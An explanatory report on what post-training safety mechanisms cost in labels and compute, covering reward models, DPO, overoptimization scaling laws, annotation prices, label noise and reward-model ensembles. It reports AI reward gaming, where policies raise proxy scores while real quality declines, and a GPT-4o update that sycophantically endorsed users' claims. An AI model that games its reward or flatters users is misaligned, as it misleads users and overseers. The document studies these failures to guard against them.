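# What Safety Mechanisms in Post-Training Cost in Data and Compute, and Who Can Afford Them

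## How post-training works and where its safety mechanisms use labels and compute

In pretraining, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code through a large language model and adjusts its parameters until it predicts each next token well. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well.

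The scores used in training are usually the weak point. They often come from a reward model, which has learned people's preferences from a limited number of examples, and training hard on imperfect scores can raise the scores while the responses get worse. Developers guard against this and related failures with ensembles of reward models, pessimistic training, held-out validation data and red-team sets. Each takes labelled data, computing time or both, so a developer's budget limits how many it can use.

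### From base model to assistant

Most descriptions of post-training still start from the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the developer trains the base model to give high probability to every token of those responses. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says that InstructGPT used around 10,000 instruction examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million.

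Written examples can teach a model only some of the safe behaviour a developer wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that harmlessness, politeness and tone rarely have one correct response, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The label can come from a person or from another language model, which is called AI feedback. These labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent. Pairs also work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the model in training or a close relative (Lambert, *Preference Data*). Because different models write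 differently, a team that switches to a new base model may need new pairs.

The developer then fits a reward model to the pairs. This is typically a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and response. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

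If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises A's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log P(the preferred response wins). If the model puts A one point ahead, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B, in which case training pulls the two rewards back towards each other. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding five points to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

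With the reward model fixed, the developer optimizes the policy, which is the language model in training. The loop is short: draw a batch of prompts, let the policy respond, score the responses, and update the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the reference is normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the log-probability of a response under the policy, subtract its log-probability under the reference, and average over the policy's own responses. If the policy gives its typical response ten times the probability that the reference gave it, the divergence is about 2.3. The whole second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, and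 β sets how heavy the charge is.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's parameters. The developer samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The resulting divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. This method needs no reinforcement learning, but every answer requires n generations for as long as the model is in service.

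Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference's. The developer substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches 80 per cent or more of the final performance at far lower cost. Imperfect scores are still a problem, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that quality rises and then falls with DPO-type methods, much as it does with explicit reward models.

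For mathematics and code, a program can often check a response directly by comparing the final answer or running tests. Reinforcement learning on these verifiable rewards now takes up much of post-training. Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes several 2026 recipes that train a group of specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Preference labels therefore make up a smaller share of post-training than they did in 2022. They still matter a great deal for safety, because no simple test can determine whether a reply is manipulative, flattering or subtly dangerous.

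### Overoptimization

A learned reward only approximates what people want, so a policy can earn a higher reward without getting better at what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers set aside 10% of these for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy using only a proxy's scores, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

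The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose, levelled off and fell, and overoptimization is the stretch after its peak. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are now constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The peak lies at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the curve is back at zero, and the policy is no better than before optimization. Under reinforcement learning the same shape appeared with log d in place of the second d, and a much larger divergence went into reaching the peak.

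As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold reward declined later and more gently. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data produced the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for budgeting, because it means that computing time cannot simply replace labels.

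Gao and colleagues found less benefit in the KL penalty. In their set-up, it acted like early stopping and did not give the policy a higher gold reward for a given divergence. They warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, refreshing the reward model with new labels k times during training raises the final gold reward under reinforcement learning by β · d · log k.

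All this came from GPT-3-era models with artificial labels, and the experiment left out any gap between what annotators mark and what people want. It also left the effect of data size without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in gold reward can be at most

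σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread in quality among responses, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Taking p as 1 and K as large enough not to bind, a move from 40,000 comparisons to 80,000 raises the ceiling by 3 per cent, and a move to 400,000 raises it by about 10. (A smaller p makes the percentages larger.)

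The measured peaks followed the square-root-of-log curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and growth in direct proportion to M fitted badly, so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers used no human labels and trained no policies; they reweighted or selected from responses that a fixed model had already produced. Still, a developer with tens of thousands of pairs should not expect to avoid overoptimization by adding a few thousand more, and this is a large part of the case for spending on other protections.

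### What the four mechanisms do

Each reward model has its own errors, and optimization steers the policy towards responses that the model scores too highly. To build an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. Coste and colleagues used five models in their main experiments. An ensemble needs no extra labels, but it multiplies the computing time for training reward models and scoring responses by the number of models.

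Pessimism addresses responses unlike any in the preference data, for which a high reward may be little more than a guess. The developer scores each response by a low estimate of its reward, such as the lowest in the ensemble or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Estimating the uncertainty takes compute, and the method also needs labels with good coverage, meaning that they represent the responses the trained policy will give. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that pessimism succeeds where the plain estimate can fail, but only under a coverage condition.

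Held-out preference data can show when a reward model's scores no longer track what people actually prefer. Scoring responses to new prompts with the same reward model doesn't reveal this, because an overoptimized policy scores well on those too. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic addressed the problem by splitting its preference data in half, training a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimizing a policy against one, and scoring the policy with both. This check requires withholding labels from training, and either training a second reward model or collecting new judgements of the policy's responses.

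A red-team set consists of prompts written to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour, together with judgements of the responses. It can reveal particular failures that a good average score hides. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after three days because the updated model endorsed nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, the update had done well on offline benchmarks and users in trials had preferred it, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Red-team sets mostly require staff time and labels, and each new version of the model needs new judgements.

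### Kinds of cost

These mechanisms use labels, compute and staff time, and they can reduce the model's general ability. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, suggests converting that loss into compute. If the safer model needs best-of-2 sampling on every query to match its former performance, the loss is equivalent to a 100 per cent increase in compute when the model is used. He also counts delay. The InstructGPT pipeline took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, once the code and data existed.

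Some costs are fixed. Training code, labelling instructions and a first red-team set take roughly the same effort for a small model as for a large one. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, and that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. Fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller budget. Other costs grow with use. Scoring costs rise with the number and length of responses, the size of the reward model and the number of models in the ensemble.

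Trial runs can use far more compute than the final run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) traced the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 and found that 82 per cent went to experiments, failed runs and comparisons rather than the final models. In every post-training stage, development took more than 91 per cent of the GPU-hours, or more than ten for each one spent on the final run. An estimate based on one clean run leaves out this development compute.

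### Three developers and a standard example

Budgets differ so widely that one estimate cannot serve everybody. The comparison here uses three sizes of developer, and the boundaries are assumptions:

- A small team has up to about $50,000 and fine-tunes an existing model, usually an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Pretraining is not wholly beyond such a budget: the developers of *Puro-2B* (2026) trained a model of about 2 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090.
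- A mid-size developer has a few million dollars to train a model of about 30 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the best public anchor: 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. The figure mostly covers one application of a finished recipe, without the research that led to it.
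- A frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, has hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The mechanisms are easier to compare fairly if we estimate the labels and compute each one needs for the same job. The standard example is a modest fine-tuning run that a small team could attempt.

| Quantity | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward model | 8 billion parameters each | Scoring a response takes a full pass through a model as large as the policy |
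| Preference pairs | 40,000 | Far above the threshold of about 2,000 |
| Response length | 1,000 tokens, ignoring the prompt | 80 million tokens in one pass over the pairs |
| Responses scored in reinforcement learning | 1 million | 1 billion tokens for each reward model to read |
| Hardware | H100 GPU at $2 an hour | Cost of compute is proportional to GPU-hours |
| Speed | 4×10^14 useful operations a second | About two-fifths of the chip's rated peak |

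The response length is the least certain of these assumptions. Morrison and colleagues report that responses from Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, so a team training a reasoning model should expect at least ten times the scoring work. The total looks realistic for an ordinary assistant, since reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct processed about 564 million tokens, compared with 18.7 billion for the reasoning version.

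The assumed speed applies to training and scoring, where a GPU can handle many tokens at once. Generating responses is much slower because the policy must produce them one token at a time. A developer has to generate responses with or without an ensemble or a pessimistic score, so the example leaves generation out of its estimates for those two mechanisms.

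## Working out what a preference label costs

The 40,000 preference pairs in the standard example could cost a developer anywhere from $32 to several million dollars, depending on who compares the responses and how carefully. Published prices are hard to compare because some cover only wages while others include a vendor's margin, and because a comparison can take from a few seconds to several minutes.

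### Crowd workers and trained contractors

The cheapest human labels come from crowd platforms, where a developer posts short tasks for anyone who qualifies. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.45 for 20 choices between two options, or about 7 cents a choice. The survey took 26 minutes on average instead of the expected ten, which cut the pay to $3.33 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage. Paying the intended $8.70 an hour would have cost 19 cents a choice. The paper also discarded answers from workers who failed attention checks, so each usable label cost more than the 7 cents paid per choice.

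Other simple tasks cost about the same. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having a person on Prolific judge whether a TikTok comment was hate speech cost 8 cents, with the platform's fee adding a third to the wages. Annotators for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) earned €14 an hour and compared about 90 pairs of code samples an hour, or 16 euro cents a pair. Asking for a written reason for each choice cut the expected pace to six pairs an hour and raised the price to €2.50 a pair.

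These rates are too low for the standard example, because its responses are long. Two responses of 1,000 tokens each come to roughly 1,500 words, which take six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At $15 an hour, that is $1.50 a pair before any platform fee. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, arrived at a similar $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing a 2022 bill of at least $60,000 for crowd workers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples those workers produced. The bill covers only labour, and it came from a red-teaming project, so it is only a proxy for the price of comparisons.

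A developer can also train its own annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of open reward models, reports using fewer than 20 and estimates the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Some of the researchers labelled without pay, which helps to explain the low figure. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and could consult search engines and language models. Together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 40,000 pairs would take three to five months.

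Buying from a vendor costs more. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts a piece of human preference data at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

The price of a preference pair depends on how many people judge it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 40,476 pairs, almost exactly the size of the standard example. Three to five people judged each pair independently and justified each choice in a sentence or two. The vendors Scale AI and Translated supplied more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries. The pairs that survived filtering required at least 121,000 judgements, and possibly over 200,000. NVIDIA has not published what it paid. For the previous dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) states only that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs. At $1 a judgement,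 the newer dataset would have cost $121,000 to $202,000.

### Domain experts

Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. The cost per label of such annotators is poorly documented. Lambert's figure of "above $10" is the closest available to a market price. It is plausible, because an expert who charges $60 an hour and compares six pairs an hour costs $10 a pair.

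Zhu and Kang use a much higher figure, $100 an item, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They assumed this figure rather than observing it, and it applies to high-quality training problems with answers, which take longer to produce than a comparison of two finished responses. For preference pairs, $10 is the better working price and $100 is an upper limit.

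### AI feedback

Lambert puts the price of an AI label at under a cent, even with a frontier model. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) estimates that an AI label costs $0.001 to $0.01 and a human label $0.50 to $1.00, taking the human range from 2021 work. Labels for short texts cost about $0.001 each, the bottom of the AI range. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28.

Banerjee and colleagues give the fullest accounts of labeling costs. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and both responses. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged each pair 32 times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the majority verdict became the label. Each pair cost 1.02 cents for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization, nearly all of it spent on judging.

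Their pairs were much shorter than those in the standard example, but we can adjust the price using the published token counts. The judge cost $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written, and it wrote about 390 tokens per vote on helpfulness. Reading two 1,000-token responses for each of 32 votes takes 64,000 tokens, or 1.9 cents. Writing the 32 votes takes about 12,400 tokens, or 0.7 cents. The total is 2.6 cents a pair, or roughly $1,040 for all 40,000 pairs. With a single vote per pair, all 40,000 would cost about $32.

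| Label source | Price per pair | 40,000 pairs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, one vote | $0.0008 | $32 | Token prices from Banerjee and colleagues, adjusted for length |
| AI feedback, 32 votes | $0.026 | $1,040 | The same |
| Crowd workers, short items | $0.07–0.19 | $2,900–7,600 | *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, 2026; too low for long responses |
| Own trained annotators | $0.10–0.70 | $4,000–28,000 | *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025; AI tools allowed |
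| Crowd workers, long items | $1.30–1.55 | $52,000–62,000 | Banerjee and colleagues, from a 2022 bill; labour only |
| Contractors through a vendor | $1–10 | $40,000–400,000 | Lambert, 2026; one judgement per pair |
| Domain experts | $10–100 | $400,000–4 million | Low end Lambert, 2026; high end assumed by Zhu and Kang |

Crowd-worker labels for the whole set would cost slightly more than a small team's entire budget of $50,000. AI labels would cost about 2 per cent of that budget.

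### How a contract runs

Buying labels from a vendor is more like commissioning a project than ordering from a price list. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor first agree on terms, then on long written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. The buyer must book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead and cannot always postpone them if its model is running late. The vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first batches are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

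Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract of this kind. That is an example and not any vendor's published minimum, but it shows why the smallest available contract matters more to a small buyer than the unit price. Let u be the price per pair, N the number of pairs the buyer needs and C the smallest contract on offer. The cost of each pair the buyer actually needs is

max(u · N, C) / N

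With u at $1.30 and N at 40,000, the labels cost $52,000 at the unit price. If the minimum C is $500,000, the buyer pays $12.50 for each pair it needs. Halving the unit price would not lower the bill; the vendor would just deliver more labels than the buyer had planned to use. A laboratory that needs a million pairs pays $1.3 million, which is above the minimum, so the same discount saves it $650,000. At $1.30 a pair, the minimum only affects buyers that need fewer than about 385,000 pairs.

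Discarded batches add to the price too. Throwing out a quarter of the labels raises the cost of the rest by a third.

Small buyers also have less bargaining power. Good annotators are in limited supply, and Lambert writes that vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers, while a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, which is harder for a small team to do. Default terms also often forbid the buyer to release the data, which is a problem for open projects.

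Even a developer that can afford preference labels may get little benefit from them. Because the pairs should be on-policy, the developer needs working training code and evaluations before the first batch arrives. A team doing this for the first time may find that the labels are not helping, but until the contract ends it may still have to supply responses from a model it no longer trusts. A developer may also need more than one contract. Meta collected 14 rounds of data for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* concludes that few teams can make full use of human data.

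A developer can avoid the minimum by using a crowd platform. All the human work in the hate-speech study cost $416. But the developer then has to recruit, instruct and check the annotators itself, an effort that lasted about nine months for *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

### How noise raises the price

Annotators make mistakes and disagree, so a label is worth less than its price suggests. Suppose that a careful annotator would prefer response A with probability ½ + δ, and that random errors flip a share e of the labels. The probability of seeing a label for A is then

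(1 − e)(½ + δ) + e(½ − δ) = ½ + (1 − 2e)δ

The errors shrink the gap between the two responses by a factor of 1 − 2e. When δ is small, meaning that the choice is close, the sampling error in the observed share is about 1/(2√n) for n labels. To keep the smaller gap equally clear of the sampling error, √n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2e), and so

labels needed = (labels needed without errors) × 1/(1 − 2e)²

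If 55 per cent of careful judgements favour A, it takes 400 labels to put that result two standard errors away from an even split. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the expected share favouring A falls to 52.5 per cent and the number of labels needed rises to 1,600. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels multiplies the original 400 by 1.6, flipping 30 per cent by 6.3, and flipping 40 per cent by 25.

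Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound with the same dependence on noise. For a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2e)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of policy parameters. Holding the bound constant while e rises again requires n to grow by 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, a simplified form of policy and good coverage, so it supports the scaling more than any exact number.

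Labelling errors increase the number of labels needed least when the choice is close. If 90 per cent of careful judgements favour A, an error rate of 25 per cent means it takes about nine times as many labels to estimate that share with the same precision. In practice, annotators probably make fewer mistakes on such clear pairs, which would offset some of the difference.

A developer rarely knows e, but can estimate it by having two people label the same pairs. If each makes independent errors at rate e, they agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1, so the multiplier is 1/(2a − 1). Annotators usually agree 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to figures cited by Coste and colleagues, which corresponds to a multiplier from five down to two. Banerjee and colleagues report 63 per cent agreement in Anthropic's early helpfulness data, which implies an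 error rate of about 25 per cent. This conversion probably overstates the noise, because it counts every disagreement as a mistake and some are real differences in taste.

With 25 per cent noise, the 40,000 pairs carry about as much information as 10,000 error-free ones. Matching 40,000 clean pairs would take 160,000 noisy ones, or $208,000 at $1.30 each. A developer should therefore compare suppliers on the price of a label multiplied by the number of labels needed to match one clean label. By that measure, an 80-cent label with a 30 per cent error rate costs $5.00 per clean label, while a $1.30 label with a 15 per cent error rate costs $2.65.

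Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority cuts a 25 per cent error rate to about 16 per cent. The remaining noise still more than doubles the number of pairs needed compared with clean labels, and each pair now uses three labels, so the total is more than six labels for every clean one. Labelling each pair only once would take four. New pairs are therefore usually better value for training, provided that prompts and responses are cheap. Repeated judgements make more sense for test data, where each label needs to be right, and for identifying careless annotators.

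### Labels compared with compute

For a small fine-tuning run, human labels cost far more than the computation that uses them. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short mathematics examples took an hour and $1.75 in GPU rental. That is about $0.0002 per example, or $7 for 40,000 examples. The paper gives $0.00001 per example, which does not follow from its own figures.

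Zhu and Kang argue that labels also cost more than compute at the frontier. They compared the estimated 2024 revenues of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported compute cost of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling companies' combined revenue was 3.1 times the total compute cost.

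The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue covers all customers and services, not just labels for those six models, but excludes what laboratories pay annotators they employ directly. The compute total includes only final training runs. If those runs made up 18 per cent of all compute, as Morrison and colleagues found for Olmo 3, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 0.6 and compute would be the larger cost. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of this to one fast-growing company, Mercor. That figure is hard to accept, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and an 88-fold rise in the total would require an implausibly small industry the year before.

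Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 an item. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of compute for reinforcement learning, which makes the data 28 times as expensive as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of compute, for a ratio of 167. Zhu and Kang note that the data would still cost more than the compute at $10 an item. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 an item for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. An expert costs more than that and an AI label far less, so whether data costs more than compute depends on whether people or models produced it. The estimate is good evidence that the industry spends heavily on human data, but it is too weak as evidence for any particular ratio to be used as a multiplier in a budget.

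### When AI feedback is expensive

A developer pays for a labelled dataset once. If it instead uses a language model to score every response during reinforcement learning, it pays for each response, which can become very expensive if the scoring model needs outside tools.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked out such a case in *Features as Rewards*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model to retract or correct its own false statements. Checking whether a correction is true normally requires a search, and the obvious judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web access, at $35 per thousand searches. Each training step used 32,768 samples. At one search per sample, 300 steps come to 9.8 million searches, or $344,064.

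They instead used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether Gemini would accept a correction. Scoring the same 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 H200 GPUs at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818, about a ninetieth of the price. The complete system, which also uses probes to find errors and picks the best of 32 corrections, reduced false statements by 58 per cent. The trained model without those extra steps accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction.

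The comparison is rough because both figures omit some costs. The $344,064 covers only search fees, assuming one search per sample, and excludes the judge's tokens, so the real bill could be higher. The $3,818 excludes the Gemini labels used to train the probes, which a developer copying the method would still have to buy, though only once.

At the same search price, judging the one million responses in the standard example would cost $35,000, or 70 per cent of a small team's budget. A judge that reads each response once without searching would cost about $500 at the token prices in *Human or Synthetic?*. Price is therefore a serious obstacle to using AI feedback for factual accuracy, but a minor one for tone or politeness.

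### What AI labels lose

The noise formula applies only to random errors, which average out as labels accumulate. A judge that consistently prefers long or flattering answers makes the same mistake each time, so extra labels won't correct it. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that an AI judge does. More data brings the reward model closer to the AI judge's probability, even if that is far from the person's. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse.

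The gap between human and model labels depends on the question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled pairs that people had already checked. Language models working alone matched the checked labels on 75 per cent of objective pairs and 63 per cent of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched 81 and 76 per cent. Models given similar human-labelled examples did best, at 93 and 84 per cent, but the comparison may favour them because the original annotators had also used language models. Judging whether a reply is manipulative or condescending is more subjective than objective, so the models' lower scores on subjective pairs are the most relevant to safety.

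Whether human or synthetic labels are the better value also depends on the task. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic pairs at equal cost. For helpfulness, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. One model's win rate against reference answers fell from 88 to 79 per cent as spending rose from $400 to $1,000. Human data made almost no difference at those budgets, which bought fewer than 800 pairs, but at $13,000 it overtook synthetic data for two of the three models. For summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

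The researchers priced HelpSteer3 pairs at $1.30 each in the helpfulness comparison, although three to five people had judged every pair, so human data was a worse bargain than it looked. But the comparison may have favoured synthetic data in another way, because a language model decided which responses won, and it may share some preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data. The researchers compared its judgments with those of two people on only 50 examples per task, and found about as much agreement as between the two people. They did not test safety, where a plausible but wrong preference does more harm.

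AI labels are also less independent of one another. In that experiment, on average 92 per cent of the judge's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. The judge is consistent, but any bias it has can affect all 32 votes. Other safety mechanisms may then miss the error. Reward models trained on the same biased labels can make the same mistake, so an ensemble's scores may not differ enough to reveal it. Checking against held-out labels from the same judge will make the error look correct. Wang and colleagues note that models also tend to prefer their own responses and those of models trained to write like them, which is a particular risk when the judge and the policy belong to the same family. Adding a second judge from a different developer would cost perhaps another $1,000 in the standard example and would expose some of these errors, but not those the two judges share.

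A modest number of human labels can recover much of the accuracy lost by using AI labels, if people label the right pairs. Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from splitting a budget between human and synthetic data without considering which pairs needed a human label. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a more selective approach, in which people labelled only 6 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 74.7 per cent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 per cent. In the standard example, 6 per cent is 2,400 pairs, which would cost about $3,100 at $1.30 each.

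*Skywork-Reward-V2* sketches a larger version for $50,000, using illustrative prices. The budget is split evenly between 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 AI labels, guided by the human ones, at 5 cents each. The plan also includes several million pairs at a cent each, which the budget would not cover. In the paper's own experiments, reward models built with human guidance reached 83 per cent on benchmarks after eight rounds of data collection, while those built with AI filtering alone levelled off at about 75 per cent.

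## Budgeting for an ensemble of reward models

An ensemble needs more compute than a single reward model but no more labels, as long as every member is trained on the same pairs. In the standard example, training five reward models and scoring all the responses with each of them costs about $110 more than using one, and the five need five times as much GPU memory. A small team can afford that. Whether it is good value depends on how often the members make different mistakes, and models trained on the same pairs from the same starting point often make the same ones.

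### Combining the scores

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the developer has to merge the rewards r₁, …, rₖ from the k members. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

- Mean: R = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- Worst case: R = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ
- Mean minus weighted variance: R = m − λv, where m is the mean of the k rewards, v is their variance, and λ sets how much disagreement counts

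Suppose five members score two responses. Response A is good, and its rewards are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Response B is poor, but something in its wording causes the first member to give it 7. The other four give it 1.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 1.8 | 7.0 | B |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Worst case | 1.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | −0.68 | A |

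Averaging cuts B's lead from 5.2 points to 0.2, but B still scores higher, so a policy trained on the mean would learn to write more responses like it. The worst-case rule gives the right answer as long as one member scores B accurately. It has no setting to tune, but it marks down a good response whenever a single member scores it too low.

The variance rule has a quirk: B's score of −0.68 is lower than any member gave it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why. They derive all three rules from one formula:

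R = −β · log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β))

The full formula gives the mean when β is very large and the worst case when β is close to zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, it gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The rewards for B are far from normally distributed, so the variance rule penalizes B too much. With β = 1, the full formula gives A 1.99 and B 1.22, which ranks A higher and keeps B's score from falling below its lowest reward.

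Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of rewards gives little information about the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of √(2/(k − 1)) for an ensemble of k members. That is 71 per cent with five members, and halving it would take 17. Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which would spare the developer the trial runs needed to tune λ.

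The members' rewards must be on a common scale before they can be combined. Training determines only the differences between rewards, so one member could score every response to a given prompt five points higher than the others do. That member would almost never supply the lowest reward, and it would inflate the variance for every response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(A) + r(B))² for each pair, which pulls the rewards towards zero. The penalty requires almost no extra compute.

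### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same 46,000 prompts for five epochs. The members had different random seeds, which changed only the initial values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In one version, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

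With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30 per cent higher than single members did on average. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75 per cent. The mean rule still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the worst-case and variance rules did not, even at n = 12,500.

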